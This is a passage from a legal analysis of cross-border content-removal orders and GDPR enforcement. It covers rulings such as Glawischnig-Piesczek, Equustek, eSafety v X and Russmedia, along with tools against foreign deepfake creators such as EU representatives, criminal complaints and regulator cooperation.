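Nine days later, the same court ruled on a dispute between Facebook and Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, a former leader of Austria's Green party. A Facebook user had called her a "corrupt oaf" and a member of a "fascist party". She wanted Facebook to remove the comment and any repetition of it.

Under the E-Commerce Directive, a hosting company isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it does know. Member states can't require it to monitor everything it stores. They can still let their courts order it to remove particular content. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case (2019), such an order can cover:

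- identical copies of content that a court has found illegal, whoever posted them;
- equivalent content, if the message is essentially unchanged and the order is specific enough that the company can use automated tools instead of making its own legal assessment;
- viewers worldwide, within the limits of international law, which the member states must take into account.

The last point is compatible with the Google ruling, though it appears to reverse it. In both cases, the court found that EU law neither requires nor forbids a worldwide order, and left the decision to national courts.

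Austria's Supreme Court, the Oberster Gerichtshof, first applied the ruling in March 2020, in a different case. A politician had posted an edited photograph of a newsreader on Facebook, with a caption accusing the public broadcaster ORF of lying. ORF owned the rights to the photograph. Iacino (2020) reports in *Cease and desist order against hosting provider* that the order ORF obtained applied only within Austria.

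The court's summary of the legal rule, *RS OGH 2020/3/30 4Ob36/20b* (2020), allows worldwide orders in principle, except for copyright claims, because copyright protection is territorial. In other cases, claimants must state clearly that they want protection beyond Austria. Otherwise, the court assumes they want it only for Austria.

In September 2020 the Supreme Court granted Glawischnig-Piesczek a preliminary injunction covering the insults and words of equivalent meaning. The court titled its English summary *Worldwide Obligation of Facebook to Cease and Desist*, and critics abroad warned that one national court was now censoring content worldwide.

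Matthias Kettemann and three other legal scholars disagree in Verfassungsblog's *No “Censor for the World”* (2020). They point out that the original order mentioned no territory and that Glawischnig-Piesczek had never asked for protection outside Austria. In 2017 the Supreme Court apparently considered it enough for Facebook to block the comment in Austria. Facebook asked an appeal court to limit the order to comments submitted from Austria, though it probably meant comments visible in Austria. The appeal court refused, and Facebook didn't raise the point again.

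The scholars have the better argument, despite the court's own heading. The Supreme Court expressly left open whether a worldwide order was justified in this case, so the ruling is weak support for worldwide orders in later cases. It is stronger support for orders against repeated posts, which can also be enforced in Ireland, where Facebook has its European headquarters, because EU countries have a system for enforcing one another's civil judgments.

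### A Canadian order against Google

The creator's whereabouts were a bigger problem in a Canadian case. Equustek, a British Columbia company that makes networking equipment for industrial machines, accused its former distributor, Datalink, of relabelling Equustek products and selling them as its own, according to Torys' *SCC Upholds Worldwide Ban on Certain Search Results* (2017). Datalink ignored several court orders and kept selling worldwide from an unknown location, according to the media-law blog Inforrm (2017).

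In September 2012 Equustek asked Google to delist Datalink's websites. Google eventually removed individual pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved its products to new pages. A court in British Columbia then ordered Google to delist the websites worldwide, and in June 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order.

The majority thought that only a worldwide order could work, because most of Datalink's customers were outside Canada. They considered the burden on Google small, since it already removed other unlawful content from its results. They regarded the conflict with foreign law as theoretical, but said Google could ask to have the order changed if it proved that complying would break another country's law. They also saw little threat to free speech, and in a passage quoted by the civil-liberties group CCLA, which took part in the case, said they had never accepted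 that "freedom of expression requires the facilitation of the unlawful sale of goods".

Two judges dissented, partly because the supposedly temporary order would in practice be permanent. Their concern was reasonable, since Inforrm notes that Equustek had permission to seek a final judgment against Datalink from June 2012 and never did.

Google then went to court in California. In November 2017 a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction against the Canadian order, finding that it "threatens free speech on the global internet", as quoted in CLAIHR's *Google v Equustek*. The ruling meant only that American courts would not enforce the order. In 2018 a judge in British Columbia refused to change the order because the California ruling did not make it illegal for Google to obey.

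### X and the stabbing video

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon in a church near Sydney. An 11-second video of the attack spread online. Some platforms took it down completely when eSafety asked them to. X did not, so the next day eSafety sent it a removal notice listing 65 posts.

X agreed to geoblock the posts in Australia. eSafety said this wasn't enough, because many Australians use virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make them appear to be in another country. Both sides accepted that these users could still see the posts unless X hid them worldwide. On 22 April eSafety obtained a temporary order requiring X to do so, but on 13 May Justice Kennett refused to extend it.

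On Kennett's reasoning, *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024) was a closer case than the result suggests. Under Australia's Online Safety Act, material counts as removed only when no user in Australia can access it. Kennett held that this includes people in Australia who use a VPN, so geoblocking did not achieve removal. But the Act requires a platform to take only "all reasonable steps" towards removal, meaning steps it is reasonable to demand of a platform.

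The judge thought a worldwide ban went too far because eSafety would be deciding what people with no connection to Australia could see, which is normally a matter for their own governments. Although the Act expressly applies to conduct abroad, he wanted a much clearer statement from Parliament before accepting that it gave a regulator this power.

Experts for both sides also agreed that an American court would not enforce the order, and Kennett worried that unenforceable orders could bring the courts into disrepute. eSafety suggested that the order might still educate or deter, but Kennett doubted that X would be educated or deterred. People could also find the video on other websites, though less easily.

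eSafety lodged a *Notice of Discontinuance* (2024) on 5 June, so the case never reached a full trial. Kennett had decided it over a weekend, and only on whether eSafety had a strong enough argument to keep the temporary order.

### Does the kind of content matter?

| Case | Content | Removal for viewers elsewhere? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Google v CNIL* | Links to personal information | EU law requires it only within the EU | EU lawmakers had not chosen to go further |
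| *Glawischnig-Piesczek* | Insults to a politician | National courts may order it | The directive sets no territorial limit |
| *Equustek* | Websites selling disputed goods | Yes | A narrower order would not have worked |
| *eSafety v X* | Footage of a real attack | No | Other governments should decide what their people can see |

The Canadian and Australian results are easier to reconcile than the two courts' general statements about the internet. In the Canadian case, Datalink was selling goods in defiance of court orders, and nobody had shown that another country would protect those sales. The stabbing video in the Australian case recorded a public event, and many countries would let people watch it.

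A realistic sexual deepfake of a private person seems closer to Datalink's websites than to the stabbing video, because it is hard to imagine a government insisting that its citizens be able to see one. The woman shown in it is also harmed when people in other countries watch it, whereas most Australians were not harmed when people abroad watched the stabbing video. However, a deepfake is a form of expression, so a court could not dismiss the free-speech question as easily as the Canadian judges did. A satirical deepfake of a president would be much closer to the stabbing video, because countries disagree about how far people may go in mocking politicians.

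### Requests that look like orders

Regulators often get content removed without issuing an order. eSafety sends platforms a few hundred "complaint alerts" a year about online abuse of adults. In the year before a tribunal examined the practice, eSafety issued only three or four formal removal notices for such abuse.

In May 2024 Celine Baumgarten, who lives in Australia, criticised a queer club for primary school pupils in posts on X and Instagram. Someone complained to eSafety. The officer handling the complaint decided the X post did not meet the legal definition of cyber-abuse, because she did not think Baumgarten had intended serious harm. eSafety therefore had no power to make X remove it.

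At 6:05 p.m. on 3 June the officer reported the post to X anyway, as a possible breach of the platform's own rules. She used a web form that X reserves for legal demands, and the tribunal found that she had cited a section of the Online Safety Act as the legal basis. X blocked the post in Australia 73 minutes later and told Baumgarten it had done so to comply with Australian law. Instagram left its copy up. In August X restored the post and said the block had been an error.

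eSafety argued that Baumgarten could not challenge the alert because it was only an informal request. The tribunal disagreed. It looked at what the officer had sent, not what she had intended, and decided that it amounted to a removal notice, which users can challenge. In *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026), the Full Court of the Federal Court dismissed eSafety's appeal on 18 February 2026.

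A regulator can presumably still tell a platform that a post may break the platform's rules, as long as the message doesn't look like a legal demand. This may be the quickest route for a victim, since a platform can delete content under its own rules in every country without anyone settling which law applies. But it works just as well on lawful posts. Baumgarten found out only because X wrote to her. A creator who had moved abroad might never notice that a post had disappeared in one country, and would have to challenge the decision from a distance.

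### When a website shares responsibility

On 2 December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a website's operator can also be responsible under the GDPR for what its users post. The case concerned Russmedia, which ran a Romanian classified-ads website. Someone had posted an ad falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

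According to Gibson Dunn's *European Data Privacy Newsletter* (2026), the court held that a hosting company can be a joint controller with the advertiser if it has a decisive influence over the processing and uses the data for its own purposes. The host then has its own GDPR duties and can't avoid them by relying on the E-Commerce Directive's protection for neutral hosts. These duties include checking who is placing an advertisement that contains sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life.

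The ruling could help people whose images appear in work by a creator who has left the EU. Whether the GDPR covers a creator in Dubai may depend on how a court reads "such data subjects" in the offering test. But if he publishes through a platform that has an establishment in the EU and is a joint controller, the establishment test can cover the platform's part in publishing the video. The victim could then complain about a company with a known address and money in Europe.

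It is less clear which platforms the ruling covers. A company that only rents out server space, without knowing what is on it, still looks like a neutral host. A subscription platform that promotes videos, sets the terms of sale and takes a share of the price looks more like Russmedia. Social networks fall between the two, and a court could distinguish their ordinary posts from classified advertisements.

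Checking content before publication can also keep out genuine material. A website that risks a fine for publishing a false advertisement, but nothing for rejecting a genuine one, will probably reject too many. Small websites may stop accepting sensitive material because they can't afford the checks.

### How much should a block cover?

A narrower block hides less lawful speech. Delisting one page from searches for one name affects very little else. Blocking an entire website hides everything on it, including work by people who have done nothing wrong. When the four foreign sites that Ofcom had fined shut out British visitors, adults also lost access to the sites' lawful content.

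Geoblocking preserves access for readers abroad, but people at home can get around it with a VPN. Kennett accepted that a significant number of Australians use VPNs, though he gave no figure. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the block. A block meant to keep most people from stumbling on a violent video still works if a few determined viewers get around it. It gives less protection to a woman whose colleagues are looking for a sexual deepfake of her, because they are more likely to try.

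Worldwide orders would close the gap, but other states could copy them. Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice in the Google case, warned that less democratic governments might use worldwide delisting to censor the internet, according to Chambers' *ECJ confirms territorial limitations of the right to be forgotten*. If an Austrian court can order an insult to an Austrian politician removed worldwide, it is harder to explain why an authoritarian government can't do the same for its president.

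Michael Otti and Nikolas Raunigg, two Austrian commentators whom Kettemann and his colleagues cite, think the Austrian ruling would be of little use to despots, because courts elsewhere can refuse on public-policy grounds to enforce a despot's orders. This argument is good when the government needs a foreign court's help, but less convincing when the platform has employees in the country or earns a lot of money there, because the government can then threaten the platform directly. Those ties make platforms easier to reach than creators, for despots and democratic governments alike.

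These objections are weaker when most countries would forbid the same content. Authorities could reasonably order geoblocking by default, and worldwide removal only where the content is clearly unlawful in most places and identifies a particular victim. Courts would still have to decide what "most places" means, and authoritarian governments would not feel bound by the distinction.

### What the woman in Vienna could ask for

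If a search for her name leads to the video, she can ask Google to delist the page without first finding the man in Dubai. The GDPR covers Google's search engine through its business in the EU, regardless of where the man lives or who subscribes. Google would normally have to hide the link from people searching in any member state.

If Google refused, she could complain to the Austrian authority, which might be able to order worldwide delisting. But delisting would not affect subscribers who already know the website's address or people who find the page without searching for her name.

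Her next target depends on where the man publishes:

| Where the video is | What she could try | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A platform with an office in the EU | A report under the platform's rules, a GDPR complaint or an Austrian court order | The platform may only geoblock the video |
| The man's own website, on a server rented from an EU company | A request or court order to the hosting company | He can move the website to another country |
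| A website and host with no presence in the EU | Delisting, pressure on payment companies or, if Austrian law allows it, a block by network operators | The video stays online |

Reporting the video under the platform's own rules is her cheapest option, and the platform might delete it everywhere. If it refuses, her lawyer should state expressly that she wants protection outside Austria, or the court will assume that she doesn't. The lawyer should also ask for an order covering copies. Platforms can easily recognise identical files automatically. A cropped or shortened version might count as equivalent, but a new deepfake of her probably would not, because somebody would have to assess it afresh.

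If the platform is a joint controller and its lead authority is in Ireland, the Austrian authority can still take urgent provisional measures. These apply only in Austria and last at most three months, which would allow time for a permanent decision.

Even if the platform deletes every copy, the man in Dubai still has the original video. He can upload it to another website, and an order against the first platform does not bind the second. In Australia, Rotondo's images were removed after he handed over his login details, but nobody in Vienna can make the man in Dubai hand over his.

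## What would make the rules enforceable across borders?

If the man in Dubai has left nothing in Europe, an authority needs another way to make him comply. EU law already requires many foreign businesses to appoint a representative in the EU. Campaigners have asked prosecutors to pursue a foreign company's managers personally. Victims can also sue for compensation, and authorities can ask their counterparts abroad for help. Some of these methods have hardly any record of use, and most work best against people who have something to lose in Europe.

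### A representative in the EU

Under Article 27 of the GDPR, a foreign business that meets the offering or monitoring test must appoint a representative in the EU, unless an exemption applies. This gives authorities and complainants an address to write to. It is less clear whether the representative is also liable for the business's violations. Recital 80 says the representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the business breaks the rules, but also that appointing one does not affect the business's own liability, as 5 Essex Chambers' *Article 27 representatives are not liable for the acts of controllers* points out.

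In *Rondon v LexisNexis*, the High Court in London considered whether a representative can be held liable for a foreign company's breaches. World Compliance, an American company, had published a database that included personal data about Baldo Sansó Rondón. He sued the company's representative, LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK, over the company's alleged breaches. On 28 May 2021 Mrs Justice Collins Rice struck out the claim, according to Law Gazette's *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK Ltd* (2021). She held that Article 27 does not make the representative a substitute defendant, and that Rondón was trying to derive a whole system of liability from a recital. If lawmakers had wanted such a system, they would have said so more clearly in the articles, according to Wiggin's *High Court rules that the EU representative of a foreign data controller*.

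The EDPB had moved in the same direction. Its draft guidelines let authorities start enforcement "against" a representative, but the final version changed this to "through", according to Mondaq's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on the territorial scope*. BCLP's *Who, sir?* reports that the representative's own duties under the UK GDPR are limited to keeping records of processing and giving the regulator any information it orders the representative to provide, but that national laws in the EU may go further.

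*Rondon* does not bind EU courts, but its interpretation of the text is convincing. Under that interpretation, a representative does little more than receive documents. Having one would have helped Greece deliver its decision to Clearview, which never sent anyone to collect it from the Greek consulate, but it would not have got the fine paid.

Article 13 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms, hosting companies and similar services, lets authorities hold a foreign service's representative liable for the service's breaches. This gives representatives a reason to check their clients and ask risky ones for a deposit. The drawback is that sensible firms would refuse to represent the websites regulators worry about most.

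| Law | Who must appoint a representative | What the representative has to do or answer for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Foreign businesses that meet the offering or monitoring test, with exemptions | Keep records and provide information |
| Digital Services Act | Foreign online services that operate in the EU | The same kind of contact work, plus possible liability for the service's breaches |
| AI Act | Foreign providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models, except many open-source models | Keep documents, cooperate with authorities, and resign if the provider breaks the rules |
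| French influencer law | Influencers based outside Europe who target a French audience | Answer official requests |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Foreign AI businesses above a certain size | Deal with the government on safety measures |

Under an unusual provision of the AI Act, a representative that believes its client is breaking the Act must resign and tell the authorities why, so it acts partly as an informant. For high-risk systems, this duty will matter only once the postponed rules apply.

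The man in Dubai doesn't need a representative under the AI Act, because he uses an AI system but doesn't provide one. If the GDPR still covers him, he probably needs a representative under that law, because the exemption for occasional, low-risk processing is unlikely to apply to someone who sells sexual deepfakes for a living.

### What if the firm appoints nobody?

Bird & Bird's *Interpretation of Art 27 representative liability under the EU GDPR* notes that the Dutch authority fined Locatefamily.com on 12 May 2021 for having no representative in the EU. The authority then could not collect the fine, partly because the website had nobody in the EU.

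On 10 May 2023, Austria's data protection authority ordered Clearview AI to erase a complainant's data and name a representative, according to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023). Vlačihová later reported in *60 miliard tváří*, an article for the Czech news site Lupa, that Clearview still had no representative, which made it harder for regulators to deliver documents.

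So the duty mainly influences businesses that want to stay on good terms with European authorities. It would have more force if, for example, payment companies had to ask foreign sellers for their representative's name before handling money from European customers. In an article on the filming of women in Ghana and Kenya, ISS Africa similarly suggests that payment processors and telecommunications regulators could help cut off the income from such footage. Requiring payment companies to check for a representative would also burden harmless sellers. A potter in Oregon with ten customers in Berlin might have to pay for a representative or stop selling to them.

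### The criminal complaint against Clearview's managers

On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers. Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states add penalties, and Austria has made some data protection violations a crime. Section 63 of its Data Protection Act covers, among others, people who use or publish personal data they obtained unlawfully, if they intend to enrich themselves or harm someone. The maximum sentence is one year in prison. Clearview's executives could face personal liability and possibly jail, as Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported.

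To collect a fine, an authority has to find property, but a criminal court can also act against a person who travels. noyb says that the managers would be at risk "in particular if traveling to Europe", and that prosecutors could use procedures that work across the EU. The most important of these is the European arrest warrant, under which police in Paris could arrest someone wanted by an Austrian court. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least 12 months, so section 63 only just qualifies, and the country asked to make the arrest may require that the conduct be a crime there too.

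Extradition from the United States looks unlikely. The EU's extradition agreement with the US covers only crimes punishable by more than one year in prison in both countries, and the maximum under section 63 is exactly one year. That makes travel the main risk for Clearview's managers. Anthony Rotondo's arrest on holiday in Australia showed how much an arrest can change, but he badly wanted to go there. An executive with no customers in Europe and no family in Vienna can fairly easily give up trips to the city.

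A criminal case may also produce evidence that a data protection authority could not get. In her 2024 study, Kastlová explains that the treaties on legal assistance between the EU and the United States cover only criminal matters. An administrative authority can use them only if it expects its case to lead to a prosecution or a referral to prosecutors. The United States also has separate treaties with individual member states. Poland's provides for help even if the conduct is not a crime in the country that receives the request. The Czech treaty lets that country refuse if the conduct is not a crime there and the request would require a court order.

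A complaint is only a request to prosecute, and no charges against Clearview or its managers had been reported by early December 2026. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, argues that states run cross-border criminal cases even for stolen bicycles, and that several authorities have already confirmed that Clearview acted illegally. But those findings concern the company, and a prosecutor would have to prove what particular managers did and intended, and that Austrian criminal law covers work they did in the United States.

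A criminal complaint would cost the woman in Vienna little. Section 63 might not apply, since the man may have made the video from photographs she had published herself, but prosecutors could consider other crimes. If he has parents in Lyon, he would probably take an arrest warrant more seriously than a fine.

### Suing for compensation

American courts almost certainly won't collect a GDPR fine, because it is a penalty, but they may enforce a foreign judgment that awards compensation. Kastlová finds a strong presumption in favour of recognising foreign judgments that meet the usual conditions.

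Suppose the man had moved to Texas instead of Dubai, and the woman in Vienna wanted compensation. She would have to do the following:

1. She must find out who he is and deliver her claim in a way that an American court will accept. An international convention sets out how to do this between the countries that have joined it.
2. She must win in Austria. The GDPR lets people sue where they live, but she has to show that the law covers the video, that he broke it, and that this harmed her. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a breach without any harm is not enough, though the harm need not be serious.
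3. She must ask an American court to recognise the judgment, and prove that it is final and enforceable in Austria.
4. She must answer his objections. He has to prove most of them, for example that he had no notice of the case or that she won by fraud.
5. She must find money or property that the court can seize.

His best objection would probably be that he had too little connection with Austria for its court to have power over him. In a case against Ford, the US Supreme Court held that a company that advertises, sells and services a car model in a state must defend a claim there if that model injures a resident. The court expressly did not decide how to treat internet transactions. Her position would resemble that of the injured residents in the Ford case if he sold the video to subscribers in Austria, but if he sold it only in Texas, he could argue that his only link with Austria was that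 she lived there.

The two cases might cost more than the award. The judgment might not get the video removed either, because the uniform laws that most American states have adopted cover only money judgments. Kastlová says any other remedy would be entirely up to the American court.

The 2019 Hague Convention excludes privacy, but Kastlová thinks it is unclear what the word covers. A court that read it narrowly might still enforce some awards for GDPR violations under the convention. The United States signed the convention in 2022 but had not ratified it when she wrote.

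Compensation claims therefore work better against a company with a bank account in California than against an individual with few assets. Even when an authority can't collect its own fine, it can make a private case cheaper, because it may already have found out who made the video and how.

### Help from American regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main privacy regulator in the United States, has mutual-assistance agreements with the Irish authority from 2013 and the Dutch authority from 2019. Neither is legally binding. The Dutch agreement covers only practices that are illegal in both countries, or substantially similar to illegal ones.

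This condition can exclude cases like Locatefamily, because American law is unlikely to have anything like the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. A sexual deepfake case would be easier because the conduct looks wrong in both places, but the FTC would still need an American law it has the power to enforce.

The American statute that lets the FTC help foreign authorities has other conditions. Kastlová (2026), in *Report on international data protection enforcement cooperation*, lists reciprocity, the American public interest and the risk of harm to a significant number of people. A case against a company selling a "nudify" app with thousands of victims could easily meet the last condition, but a case about one video of one woman in Vienna might not.

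The EU–US Data Privacy Framework of 2023 has more force. American companies can choose to join it to receive personal data from the EU. Once a company publicly promises to follow the framework's principles, that promise is enforceable under American law. In a privacy case, the FTC can demand documents and testimony and ask a court for injunctions or penalties, but it can't inspect the company's offices. It has also promised to prioritize cases that European authorities refer to it.

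However, the FTC would enforce the company's promise, not the GDPR, so the framework does not help with fines that European authorities have already imposed. A company that intends to ignore European law also has no reason to join. Checking whether a company has joined takes a few minutes, so it is still worth doing before starting a case against it, as Kastlová advises.

### What authorities do for each other

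Kastlová's 2026 report draws on answers from 18 data protection authorities, in Europe and in countries with an adequacy decision, which is a European Commission finding that a country protects personal data well enough for businesses to send data there freely. Most of the authorities could in theory use their investigative powers on behalf of a foreign authority, but none had ever done so, apart from the daily cooperation within Europe. Half reported at most one case of formal cooperation with an authority outside the EU system in the past five years.

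Kastlová thinks that the law is only part of the explanation. Article 50 of the GDPR tells authorities to take appropriate steps to provide international assistance, including with investigations, and she sees nothing in its wording that requires further authorisation. But many European authorities read it narrowly, and authorities elsewhere face limits in their own national laws:

- The French authority says it needs a binding agreement concluded by the foreign ministry before it can help with an investigation.
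- The Swiss one can cooperate formally only if the other authority guarantees the same help in return.
- Canada can share information only about conduct substantially similar to what its own law forbids.
- Some authorities treat almost everything they receive as confidential, even where their law doesn't require it.

Some are also simply too small. One reported that it had a single inspector and no international department.

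Cooperation has worked when two authorities were willing and each had its own case. The British and Canadian authorities jointly investigated the genetic testing company 23andMe in 2024 and 2025. They gathered evidence together, issued a preliminary report, and wrote to the trustees when the company went bankrupt. Each was applying its own country's law, so neither was asking the other to enforce a foreign one.

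A newer arrangement, Global CAPE, is open to privacy regulators worldwide, and its rules do not expressly require the conduct to be illegal in both countries. But a regulator can decline a request if there is no "mutual interest" in the matter, which may allow it to refuse when the conduct is legal in its own country.

Kastlová looks to competition law for better models. Competition authorities exchange files more freely, partly because merging companies want quick approval and often agree to let regulators share their confidential information. A deepfake maker has no such incentive. She suggests getting consent from the victim instead, through complaint forms that let people authorise an authority to send their complaint abroad. This would cost little, and there seems to be no reason for authorities to wait.

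Her most ambitious proposal is for governments to negotiate treaties that require each country to enforce the other's data protection decisions like its own. As a first step, they could agree on how to deliver decisions across borders. A European convention from 1977 already covers the delivery of administrative documents, but only ten countries have ratified it. Neither Greece nor the United States is among them, so it could not have helped with Clearview.

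Such treaties would solve the problem of uncollected fines more directly than anything else discussed here, but they would be hardest to get from the countries where they matter most. The EU has some leverage because, as Kastlová suggests, it could ask for cooperation in return for adequacy decisions. That should appeal to a country whose companies depend on European data, but a government that attracts foreign creators by leaving them alone would give up an advantage by agreeing.

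### A statement by 61 authorities

On 23 February 2026, 61 data protection authorities and similar bodies published the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy*. They were responding to AI systems, particularly those built into social media platforms, that let people make realistic images of others without their knowledge and consent. The signatories told organisations that develop or use such systems to build in safeguards, explain what the systems can do, respond quickly to removal requests, and give children extra protection.

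The signatories promised one another very little. They "aim to share information on their approaches", as far as their laws allow. They did not promise to investigate for one another, deliver one another's decisions or collect one another's fines.

The signatories include Ghana, Kenya, France, Ireland, the UK and the EDPB, but not the FTC. Two regulators from the United Arab Emirates also signed. One covers the Dubai International Financial Centre and the other covers Abu Dhabi's equivalent, ADGM, which are special business zones with their own data protection laws. If the man works from a flat elsewhere in Dubai, neither regulator is likely to have any power over him, so their signatures probably won't help the woman in Vienna.

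The statement may still be useful as evidence. When cooperation depends on both countries disapproving of the same conduct, a lawyer can now cite it to show that authorities on several continents have publicly objected to sexual images made without consent. It would not replace a local law against such images.

### Criminal treaties

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime helps police and prosecutors preserve electronic evidence in another country and obtain it through legal assistance. Speed matters because a suspect can delete an account long before a formal request arrives. Ghana has joined the convention, but ISS Africa notes that uneven ratification, slow procedures and a lack of trained investigators limit its effect. The convention is of little use against a suspect in Russia, which has not joined.

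The United Nations adopted a wider treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. States began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025, and it needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Article 16 requires members to criminalize distributing intimate images without consent. If this were a crime in both the victim's country and the suspect's, they would meet the usual condition for legal assistance and extradition.

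However, the definition fits deepfakes badly. It describes a recording that "was private at the time of the recording", which covers a man secretly filming women in Ghana and Kenya, but a deepfake shows a scene that never happened and that nobody recorded. Members can pass broader laws, but a country that adopted only the minimum might be unable to help the woman in Vienna.

### The same tools in other hands

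Any method of enforcing rules against people abroad is also available to governments that want to silence them. Human Rights Watch and other groups opposed the UN treaty partly for this reason. Its members must help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Some countries punish criticism of the government that severely.

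The requirement that conduct be unlawful in both countries is the main protection against this. It hinders a Dutch authority pursuing a website with no representative, but it also lets Austria refuse to help a government prosecute a dissident in Vienna for mocking its president. The UN treaty allows a state to refuse legal assistance on this ground, or if it has good reason to believe the request was made to punish someone for political opinions. Both exceptions depend on the state that receives the request, and they do not protect a critic who has fled to a country with the same laws as the one he left.

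This is a reason to be careful with Kastlová's suggestion that governments should relax the requirement by asking for substantial similarity between the two laws instead of a perfect match. That seems reasonable for data protection, but it would be riskier for offences such as spreading false information, because laws with similar wording can serve very different purposes.

Local representatives carry a comparable risk, because any government that can punish them can use them to put pressure on a company. In 2021 Russia passed a law requiring large foreign internet companies to open local offices. That September, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny after officials threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia, according to press reports at the time. This risk may be an argument for the GDPR's weaker version of the representative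 requirement. The EU can at least require a published decision and an appeal to an independent court before a representative is held liable.

### Claim less, or enforce harder?

Some critics would start by narrowing the law's reach. Omer Tene and Christopher Wolf warned early on, writing for the Future of Privacy Forum, that overextending the GDPR's reach would inevitably make it unenforceable. Dan Svantesson, whom Kastlová cites, thinks that the broader a country's claim, the more justified other states are in refusing it. On this view, a narrower GDPR might get more help from foreign courts and authorities.

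The argument for stricter enforcement is that authorities have not really tried the tools they have. Kastlová's survey supports this, since it found powers that nobody has used and that therefore can't be said to have failed. noyb makes the same complaint about Hamburg's handling of PimEyes. A broad law also preserves options for later enforcement. If the GDPR stopped covering foreign creators altogether, an authority would have no GDPR decision to enforce when one of them came back, and a victim would have no GDPR claim to take to an American court.

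The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, though, since some authorities may never have used their powers for a foreign counterpart because no one asked them to. Narrowing the law would also not bring much more help in the United States, where courts refuse to collect foreign fines however modest the claim behind them.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to if authorities choose their cases well. Authorities could keep the law's broad reach for serious harm to identifiable people, where many countries have similar rules and a foreign authority might want to help, and spend less effort on purely formal violations by businesses with little connection to Europe. Lawmakers are better placed than authorities to draw that line, as Kastlová argues, for example by adding a requirement of substantial effect to Article 3(2). Until they do, each authority has to decide which cases are worth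 pursuing abroad.
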